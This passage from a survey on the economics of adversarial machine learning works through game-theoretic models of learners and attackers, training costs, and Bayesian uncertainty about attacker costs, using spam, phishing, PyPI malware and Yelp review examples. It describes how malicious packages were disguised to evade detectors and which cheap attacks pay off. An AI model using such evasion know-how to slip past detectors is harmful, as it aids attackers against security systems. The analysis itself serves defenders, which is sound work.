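The attacker in the 10% example always attacks, because the break-even rate is 9.5% and the attack succeeds 45% of the time even against the robust model. The players randomise only when the attacker controls more inputs than the learner's threshold and the break-even rate lies between the attack's success rates against the two models.

Suppose the attacker controls 20% of the inputs and the penalty for failure is 7.45 instead of 0.50, which raises the break-even rate to 60%. Attacks succeed 90% of the time against the standard model and 45% against the robust one. If the learner always used the standard model, the attacker would attack. The learner would then switch to the robust model, the attacker would stop, and the learner would switch back.

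In the only equilibrium, each player makes the other indifferent. The learner uses the standard model a third of the time, so that attacks succeed at exactly the break-even rate:

$$\tfrac13\times0.90+\tfrac23\times0.45=0.60$$

The attacker attacks half the time, so on average 10% of all inputs are adversarial examples. Each model is then correct on 86.5% of inputs.

A slightly larger penalty doesn't reduce the number of attacks in this equilibrium. If the break-even rate rises to 75%, the learner uses the standard model two thirds of the time and the attacker still alters 10% of the inputs. Attacks stop only when the break-even rate exceeds 90%, because the attacker then expects a loss even against the standard model.

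Samsinger and colleagues doubt that this equilibrium matters much in practice. They expect break-even rates close to zero, since rewards are much larger than costs and most such crimes go unpunished, so the attacker would always attack. They also call the equilibrium very unstable, because a small change in one player's probabilities gives the other a reason to stop randomising. Mixed equilibria in general have this instability, so the low break-even rate is the stronger objection. The current robust WideResNet-28-10 still fails on 32% of attacked inputs, more than three times the 9.5% in the first example.

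The result also depends on the players moving at the same time. If the learner could commit to using the robust model slightly more than two thirds of the time, and attackers believed it, the attackers' success rate would fall just below 60% and they would stop attacking. The learner would then be correct on about 91.7% of inputs instead of 86.5%.

### Adding the cost of training

Samsinger and colleagues assume that adversarial and ordinary training cost the same. This is reasonable if setting up the system costs far more than training it. Otherwise the assumption leaves out the extra computing for adversarial training, which can take many times as much as ordinary training.

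Suppose that the robust model costs an additional $K$ to train and that the learner uses it on $n$ inputs before replacing it. The switch then has to gain more than $K/n$ per input:

$$R\big[\rho\,\Delta_b-(1-\rho)\,\Delta_a\big]>\frac{K}{n}$$

Solving for $\rho$ gives a new threshold:

$$\rho>\frac{\Delta_a+K/(nR)}{\Delta_a+\Delta_b}$$

With an accuracy loss of 0.05, a robustness gain of 0.45 and $K/(nR)=0.01$, the threshold rises from 10% to $0.06/0.50=12\%$. These thresholds are calculated from Samsinger and colleagues' payoffs and are not results they published.

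The number of inputs largely determines whether the additional training cost matters. A cost of \$10,000, spread over a million inputs with \$1 at stake on each, gives the 0.01 in the example. With 10 million inputs, the threshold is 10.2%, but with 100,000 it is 30%. Below about 22,000 inputs, the robust model would not pay for itself even if every input were an attack. Frequent retraining also raises the threshold, because a learner who has to retrain every month can spread the cost of each model over only one month's inputs.

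Training costs matter most when adversarial training barely reduces accuracy. Howe and colleagues' language models usually lost no clean accuracy in adversarial training. Without a training cost, the threshold for such a model is zero, and the learner should use it no matter how rare attacks are. With a robustness gain of 0.45 and $K/(nR)=0.01$, the training cost raises the threshold to 2.2%.

Part of the improvement in image models may also have come from using more training to reduce the loss of accuracy. The robust WideResNet-28-10 was trained with 20 million synthetic images, and the top model on RobustBench with 300 million. If the additional training cost per input were 9.3% of the value at stake, the threshold for the WideResNet-28-10 would rise from 3.7% to the old 17%.

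In the mixed equilibrium, a higher training cost for the learner leads to more attacks, because the attacker has to alter 12% of the inputs instead of 10% to make the learner indifferent between the models. Higher update costs had the same effect in Liu and Chawla's game, although here the players move at the same time.

### Whether attacks cost almost nothing

The prediction that attackers will always attack holds only if costs and penalties are small compared with the reward. Phishing fits this condition fairly well, because a few days' work to evade detection is small compared with what a site can steal from many people. Allagan and colleagues found that almost every phishing site in their tests could evade the detectors with up to four days' work. Detectors that relied more on a site's infrastructure, which is harder to fake, could still be evaded with a median of up to two days' work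 because they also used the site's security certificate.

Even a tiny cost per message can make disguising spam unprofitable. Internet News' *Spam Not So Profitable?* reports an experiment in which researchers used the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to send harmless imitations of its spam. They sent 347,590,389 advertisements for a pharmacy and recorded 28 sales, or one for every 12.4 million messages. If each sale earned the spammer \$50, a million messages would bring in about \$4. A disguise that cost 0.01 cents per message would cost \$100 per million, 25 times the revenue.

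The researchers still considered Storm a healthy business and estimated that its pharmacy campaign brought in about \$7,000 a day. With such low response rates, spammers can make money only if each message costs extremely little, for example because they use one disguise for millions of messages, so attack costs largely determine which attacks are possible for them.

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, studied malicious packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. They disguised them automatically by encoding web addresses, renaming functions and adding useless code, without changing what the packages did. A detector set to flag 1% of harmless packages caught 95.3% of the malicious ones before they were disguised and 24.3% afterward.

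Of the 254 malicious packages that Montaruli and colleagues' detectors caught in 80 days of new releases, only 66 (26%) used any of these techniques, and 31 used more than one. Most would have been disguised if disguising a package took almost no effort and attackers always did it. The 26% figure somewhat understates how common disguises are, since the packages that escaped detection may have been better disguised. Attackers may also have seen little need for disguises, which gain them nothing when there is no detector to evade. PyPI had ended a trial of malware scanning after two years because it produced too many false alarms.

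### When a missed attack costs more than an ordinary error

Samsinger and colleagues acknowledge that an error on an altered input may do more harm than an error on an unaltered one, but they give both the same cost to keep the game simple.

Montaruli and colleagues also tested their malicious-package detectors on 91,949 releases from a later 37-day period, of which 216 were malicious. The adversarially trained detector caught 180 of these, missed 36 and raised 781 false alarms, making 817 errors in total. A detector that never flagged anything would have made only 216 errors, so PyPI would do better without a detector if a false alarm were as bad as a missed package.

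The detector is better than having no detector if a missed package does more than 4.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. Montaruli and colleagues put no monetary value on a missed package, but the real ratio is probably far higher, because a missed package can give an attacker control of the computers that install it, while a false alarm takes someone a few minutes to check.

The same difference affects whether adversarial training is worthwhile. The detector trained without adversarial examples caught 167 of the 216 packages and raised 786 false alarms, so adversarial training avoided 13 missed packages and 5 false alarms. If each of these 18 errors took five minutes to handle, the saving would be 90 minutes, which would hardly justify the training. If each missed package did \$1,000 of harm, the saving would be about \$13,000.

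These gains depended on how many of their adversarial examples Montaruli and colleagues added to the training data. In the earlier test, which covered 122,398 releases, adding 20% of the examples raised the number of malicious packages caught from 242 to 246. Every other share they tried lowered the number, and adding all the examples reduced it to 146. They chose the 20% share based on these results, so the later test is better evidence that it works.

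To include unequal harm in the threshold, let a missed attack cost $k$ times as much as an ordinary error. The robustness gain then counts $k$ times:

$$\rho>\frac{\Delta_a+K/(nR)}{\Delta_a+k\,\Delta_b}$$

where $R$ is still the value at stake on an unaltered input. With the same accuracy loss of 0.05 and robustness gain of 0.45, the thresholds are:

| Harm from a missed attack, relative to an ordinary error | Threshold with equal training costs | Threshold with $K/(nR)=0.01$ |
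|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 53% | 63% |
| 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.11% | 0.13% |

The first row could describe Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter, for which blocking legitimate mail was at least ten times as bad as missing spam. If a robust filter was less accurate on clean messages because it blocked legitimate mail, the learner should use it only when more than half of all messages were adversarial examples. For a bank or a hospital, where one successful attack might do as much harm as a hundred ordinary errors, the robust model is the better choice even if only 1% of inputs are attacks. Additional training would then be worth up to 40% of the value at stake on each ordinary input.

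The ratio can differ between users of the same model. Montaruli and colleagues tuned their detector to flag at most 0.1% of harmless packages for PyPI's maintainers, who have to screen thousands of releases a day. The detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms a day. For a company that used only 1,596 packages, they could allow a much higher false-alarm rate of 10%, because there were so few packages to check that this produced just 1.24 false alarms a day.

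### More attacks and less knowledge

A game that offers only one attack or none leaves out attackers who could save money with a weaker attack. *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to any number of models and attacks, and varies what the attacker knows about the model from everything to almost nothing.

Merkle and colleagues tested three network architectures, two training procedures and four attacks in several variations to get values for the payoffs. Some attacks targeted the model directly, while others were transfer attacks, which the attacker develops on a different model. The tests produced 300 combinations of accuracy, robustness and computing costs for both players. They then solved the game by computer for a wide range of values of each parameter.

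They found that attackers may sensibly choose low-effort attacks that researchers had dismissed as irrelevant in practice. Examples include transfer attacks with only a few search steps and universal perturbations, in which the attacker computes one alteration and applies it to many inputs.

Attack costs can change which attack a learner should prepare for, even when they are too low to stop anyone from attacking. Suppose a strong attack costs 2 cents and succeeds 90% of the time, while a weak one costs 0.2 cents and succeeds 80% of the time, with no penalty for failure. If a success is worth 5 cents, the strong attack earns an average of 2.5 cents and the weak one 3.8 cents. If a success is worth \$5, the strong attack earns about 48 cents more on average. Training only against the strongest attack may therefore prepare the learner for one that attackers with small rewards would not use.

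Merkle and colleagues conclude that it is rational for the learner to hide as much as possible about the system. An attacker who doesn't know the model has to develop attacks on a substitute, and these often work less well on the real target. Secrecy could reduce the attacks' success rate without lowering clean accuracy or requiring more training. But it is unlikely to be enough on its own, because some of the cheap attacks that remained worthwhile were transfer attacks, which don't require access to the learner's model.

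## When the learner does not know the attacker's costs

Most of the games described so far assume that the learner knows the attacker's gain and attack cost, or at least a bound on each. In practice, both are usually private. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, give the example of an internet security provider, which can hardly know exactly how much its attackers earn. Dasgupta and Collins note that the attacker, in turn, may not know the learner's classification costs.

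In a Bayesian game, the attacker's private costs determine its type. The learner assigns a prior probability to each type and chooses the model with the highest expected payoff. In a Bayesian equilibrium, neither the learner nor any type of attacker can do better by changing only its own strategy.

### A distribution over the attacker's costs

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, applied this idea to models that predict a number, such as a risk score. The learner chooses weights $w$, and the attacker changes each input $x_i$ to $x'_i$. In the basic version, they minimise

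$$\text{Learner:}\quad \sum_i c^L_i\,(w^{\top}x'_i-y_i)^2+\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$\text{Attacker:}\quad \sum_i c^A_i\,(w^{\top}x'_i-z_i)^2+\sum_i\lVert x'_i-x_i\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the true value and $z_i$ is the prediction that the attacker wants. The attacker's weights $c^A_i$ are private, and the learner knows only a probability distribution over them. They set how much the attacker cares about the prediction compared with the cost of altering the input, so a high weight has the same effect as a low attack cost.

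The learner can't just prepare for an attacker with the average weight. Suppose there is one input, $\lVert w\rVert^2=4$, and the attacker's weight is equally likely to be 1 or 1/36. By Tong and colleagues' formula, with $\lambda=1/c^A$, an attacker with weight 1 moves the prediction 80% of the way to its target and one with weight 1/36 moves it 10%, for an average of 45%. An attacker with the average weight, about 0.51, would move it 67% of the way. A learner who trained against that attacker would overestimate the average shift and still be unprepared for the largest.

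Großhans and colleagues' main result gives conditions under which this game has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium. It covers only squared losses like those above, not the logistic losses common in spam filtering. Guo and colleagues extended it to a broader class of smooth, convex losses. They also gave algorithms that provably converge to the equilibrium if there are finitely many types or the attacker's loss is squared, whereas the earlier method had no such guarantee.

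Both approaches solve for an equilibrium, in which the attacker's behaviour also depends on what the learner believes. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (2018) instead analyses the problem from the learner's side only. The learner describes its uncertainty about the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs, then works out the attacker's best decision for each possibility to forecast the attack. If a disguise is worth 20 to a spammer and the learner thinks its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 30, the learner forecasts a 50% chance of a disguise. It then chooses the filter with the highest expected payoff under this forecast.

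### Detecting several types of attacker

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) extends Dritsoula and colleagues' detection game to attackers whose payoffs the learner does not know. An attacker of type $i$ earns $g_i(v)$ if attack $v$ gets through and loses $h_i(v)$ if the learner detects it, so detection can take away the reward, unlike in the original game. In the notation of the general payoffs, $g_i=G-C_A$ and $h_i=F+C_A$, so types can differ in their gains, penalties or attack costs.

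Suppose that the learner wants to limit type $i$ to an average payoff of $u_i$. If it detects attack $v$ with probability $\pi(v)$, it needs

$$g_i(v)-\pi(v)\,\big[g_i(v)+h_i(v)\big]\le u_i$$

for every attack. Solving for $\pi(v)$ gives the lowest detection probability that is sufficient against this type. To limit all types at once, the learner uses the highest of these probabilities:

$$\pi(v)=\max\Big\{0,\ \max_i\frac{g_i(v)-u_i}{g_i(v)+h_i(v)}\Big\}$$

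Detecting $v$ more often than this would only add false alarms. The learner therefore only has to choose one limit per type, however many inputs are possible.

In an invented example, a bank faces thieves and card testers. Thieves earn the amount of any fraudulent payment that goes through. Testers earn $40 from any payment that goes through, because they can then sell the card as working. Neither loses anything if the bank blocks the payment. The bank limits thieves to an average gain of $100 and testers to an average gain of $30.

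| Payment | Detection needed against thieves | Detection needed against testers | Probability the bank uses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $5 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| $200 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| $1,000 | 90% | 25% | 90% |

A bank that prepared only for thieves would never check small payments, and testers would use them to earn the full $40 each time.

To produce these probabilities, the learner can draw a number $t$ between 0 and 1 for each input and flag the input if $\pi(v)\ge t$. The optimal classifiers are therefore all threshold rules on $\pi$.

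To find the best limits, the learner maximises

$$-\rho\sum_i p_i\,u_i-(1-\rho)\sum_v B(v)\,N(v)\,\pi(v)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $p_i$ is the probability of type $i$, $B(v)$ is the cost of a false alarm, and $N(v)$ is the share of legitimate inputs that look like $v$. Raising a limit lets attackers earn more but reduces false alarms. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently, but its size grows with the number of possible inputs, which is exponential in the number of features. Roussillon and Loiseau therefore replace the exact averages with averages over a labelled sample. The probability of finding an exact optimum this way approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows, and the learner doesn't need to know $\rho$, $p_i$ or $N(v)$ in advance.

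A simulated game with four types of attacker and 19 yes-or-no features had 524,288 possible inputs, but samples of 100 gave nearly optimal results. In another simulation, one of the two types preferred high values of a feature and the other low values. When one type became rare, it could use more rewarding attacks, because the learner lost little by tolerating them. A learner with a prior therefore leaves itself more exposed to attackers it considers unlikely, which is a good decision only if the prior is roughly right.

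Roussillon and Loiseau also used a real collection of 284,807 card payments, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They assumed that a fraudster gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and nothing otherwise, and that blocking a legitimate payment costs the bank a fixed fraction of the amount. The bank flagged €700 payments about 90% of the time when that fraction was 0.006, but only about 10% of the time when it was 0.074. The fraudster's average payoff from a €700 payment is therefore about €70 in the first case and €630 in the second. This experiment had only one type of attacker, so it shows how false-alarm costs affect detection but doesn't test how the method handles uncertainty about the attacker.

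The method needs less information than a game with fully known payoffs, but it still needs a lot. The learner has to know the gains and losses of every possible attacker type, and which type made each attack in its sample. An online version, which adjusts the limits after each input, also assumes that the learner finds out the attacker's type afterwards. The model assumes that the learner's loss equals the attacker's gain or a fixed multiple of it. This fits when a bank refunds stolen money, but not when attackers mainly fear prison, since the bank gains nothing from their punishment.

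### Playing against a simulated attacker

In *Playing to Learn Better*, by Dasgupta and colleagues, the learner trains several classifiers in advance, each against a different strength of attack, and then chooses among them. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that adjusting a model's parameters in every round of a game is impractical for large neural networks.

The attacker's type is the strength of the alteration, from 0 for clean data upwards. The learner can't see the strength of an incoming input, so it forms a belief $p_i$ about how common each strength is. It uses classifier $j$ with probability $s_j$. The two utilities are

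$$U_L=\sum_i p_i\sum_j s_j\,\big[P_{ij}\,v^L_{ij}-k_j\big]$$

$$U_A(i)=\sum_j s_j\,\big[(1-P_{ij})\,v^A_{ij}-c_i\big]$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that classifier $j$ correctly classifies an input of strength $i$, $v^L_{ij}$ is the value of a correct classification to the learner, and $v^A_{ij}$ is the value of an error to the attacker. The learner incurs a cost $k_j$ each time it uses classifier $j$, and the attacker incurs a cost $c_i$ to generate an input of strength $i$.

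To form its belief and choose a classifier, the learner plays against a simulated attacker:

1. The learner starts with a randomly chosen classifier and an initial belief.
2. It explores a tree of possible games to a depth of 20, with the two players moving in turn. At each of its moves, it sets the probabilities of using the classifiers. One rule picks the best response under the current belief. Another adds a bonus for options that the search has rarely tried.
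3. The simulated attacker sees these probabilities, selects a strength, and sends ten inputs altered at that strength.
4. Both players receive their payoffs. The search passes these back up the tree, so that it can identify the moves that lead to high payoffs.
5. The learner updates its belief from the strengths the simulated attacker used. It either counts how often each strength followed each classifier, a method called fictitious play, or applies Bayes' rule.
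6. It repeats the process, for ten trials in the experiments.

### The test on Yelp reviews

Dasgupta and colleagues tested this on Yelp reviews, which a neural network had to classify as positive or negative. They trained the network on 560,000 clean reviews and used another 38,000 for testing. The attack replaces the character that most influences the network's classification, and its strength is the number of times it does this. The researchers then made two robust versions of the network by training it further on 200,000 adversarial examples each, one at strength 1 and the other at strength 2.

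They measured each classifier's accuracy on 50,000 reviews at each attack strength. They then tested the learner's mixtures of classifiers on data in which 98% of the inputs had the same attack strength.

| Main type of input | Ordinary classifier | Trained at strength 1 | Trained at strength 2 | Mixture, best response | Mixture, with bonus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 93.9% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 93.2% |
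| Strength 1 | 86.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% | 86.7% | 87.2% |
| Strength 2 | 77.1% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 80.8% | 80.6% |
| Strength 3 | 68.1% | 70.6% | 75.0% | 70.9% | 72.2% |

The classifier trained at strength 2 is the best or within 0.3 points of the best in every row. Both mixtures are 0.7 to 4.1 points less accurate than this classifier alone, so a learner who cares only about accuracy has no reason to mix.

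The learner used the three classifiers in these proportions:

| Main type of input | Best response: ordinary, strength 1, strength 2 | With bonus: ordinary, strength 1, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58%, 10%, 32% | 44%, 29%, 27% |
| Strength 1 | 34%, 47%, 19% | 40%, 24%, 36% |
| Strength 2 | 29%, 28%, 43% | 24%, 25%, 51% |
| Strength 3 | 32%, 32%, 36% | 40%, 20%, 40% |

The results only partly support Dasgupta and colleagues' conclusion that the learner matched its classifiers to the attacks. With the best-response rule, the learner used the matching classifier most often for the first three types of input. With the bonus, however, it used the classifier trained at strength 1 least often against attacks of strength 1.

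The frequent use of the ordinary classifier is harder to justify. It was the least accurate of the three in every row, so only a lower cost could make it worth using. Dasgupta and colleagues report that the mixtures had a higher utility than the classifier trained at strength 2. However, they give no numerical values for the costs or rewards, so readers can't tell whether the saving was realistic.

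The learner also has little reason to mix classifiers when the attacks don't respond to its choice. The utility of a mixture is a weighted average of the utilities of its classifiers, so for any fixed belief, a single classifier can do at least as well. Mixing can still help against an attacker who adapts, as in Samsinger and colleagues' game, but in these tests the researchers fixed the proportions of the attacks in advance.

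In a separate test, the learner's belief came within 5% of the true distribution of strengths in about six trials, averaged over ten runs. Fictitious play converged faster than Bayes' rule but was less precise. This result is limited because the attacker was part of the learner's own simulation, where the learner can count the strengths directly. Real attackers don't label their messages by strength, and if the simulation assumes the wrong attack costs, the learner can converge quickly on a wrong belief.

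### When the cheaper classifier wins

The published accuracies make it possible to work out how large a cost difference would have to be. Suppose that a correct verdict is worth 10 cents to the learner and that using the three classifiers costs 0, 0.1 and 0.2 cents per review, in order of strength. Some reviews are attacks of strength 2 and the rest are clean. The learner's average payoffs, in cents per review, are:

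| Share of attacks | Ordinary classifier | Trained at strength 1 | Trained at strength 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | **9.05** | 9.03 | 8.95 |
| 45% | 8.63 | **8.65** | 8.64 |
| 70% | 8.21 | 8.27 | **8.33** |

The ordinary classifier is best if attacks make up less than about 36% of reviews, and the one trained at strength 2 is best if they make up more than about 49%. If all three classifiers cost the same to use, the ordinary one would never be best, and the one trained at strength 2 would be best whenever attacks exceeded about 10%.

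Equal costs are probably more accurate here, since the three classifiers have the same architecture and differ only in their training. Dasgupta and colleagues use several classifiers partly because of the costs of obtaining adversarial data and training on it. But their formula includes a cost each time the learner uses a classifier, not when it trains or updates one. Once the learner has trained all three, using the ordinary one doesn't recover any of the training cost. Training only the version for strength 2 would have taken half as many adversarial examples as training both robust versions.

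A charge per use makes more sense when a defence costs more to run, or when the learner is still deciding which classifiers to train and includes a share of the training cost in the charge.

### Adding unknown attack costs to the example

The example so far has a fixed share of attacks, but in the paper's equations the attacker chooses the attack's strength after seeing the learner's strategy. Suppose the attacker now controls every review, gains 10 cents from each error, and pays for each character replaced. An attacker who alters nothing still gains from the learner's ordinary errors.

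If each character costs 0.8 cents, the attacker's best choice against the ordinary classifier is strength 3. The learner errs on 31.9% of these reviews, so the attacker earns $3.19-2.40=0.79$ cents on average, compared with 0.61 cents for clean reviews. Against either robust classifier, the attacker does better by altering nothing. If each character costs only 0.4 cents, the attacker uses strength 3 against all three classifiers. With the same costs of use as before, the learner's payoffs in cents are:

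| Classifier | Attacker pays 0.8 cents per character | Attacker pays 0.4 cents per character |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 6.81 | 6.81 |
| Trained at strength 1 | **9.33** | 6.96 |
| Trained at strength 2 | 9.20 | **7.30** |

The ordinary classifier is now the worst choice in the first column because it is the only one that makes attacking worthwhile, even though it costs nothing to use. The classifier trained at strength 1 is the best choice there because it deters the attack at a lower cost than the stronger one.

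A learner who doesn't know the attack cost has to weigh the two columns. If $q$ is the probability that a character costs the attacker 0.4 cents, choosing the strongest classifier over the other robust one gains about 0.35 cents with probability $q$ and loses about 0.13 cents otherwise. The strongest classifier is therefore the better of the two if $q$ is above about 27%. The learner doesn't need a precise estimate of $q$, since 50% and 90% lead to the same choice.

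### Preparing for a range of costs

Some recent research still assumes that the learner knows the costs. In strategic classification, people alter their own features to get a favourable decision, such as admission to a college. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) studies a learner that judges such people one at a time and updates its rule as it goes. The learner's algorithm has access to the cost of each alteration, and people alter their features whenever they can get a favourable decision for a cost below 1.

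*Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) instead gives the learner a set of possible costs, without probabilities, and uses robust optimisation, which optimises for the worst case in the set. In the Yelp example, a learner who knew only that each character costs either 0.4 or 0.8 cents would choose the classifier trained at strength 2, because its worst payoff, 7.30 cents, is higher than the others'. It would choose this classifier even if the lower attack cost were very unlikely, whereas a learner with a prior would choose the one trained at strength 1 whenever $q$ was below 27%.

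The 2026 paper also allows the set of possible costs to depend on the classifier. For example, a college that gives more weight to extracurricular activities can change how hard it is for applicants to manipulate those activities and, to a lesser extent, their test scores. In the experiments, a classifier trained to account for this dependence was more accurate than one that ignored it, because its weights raised the cost of manipulation. The choice of filter also affected the attack cost for Lowd and Meek's spammer. To use this effect, a learner has to estimate the attacker's costs under each possible model, which is harder than estimating them for its current model.
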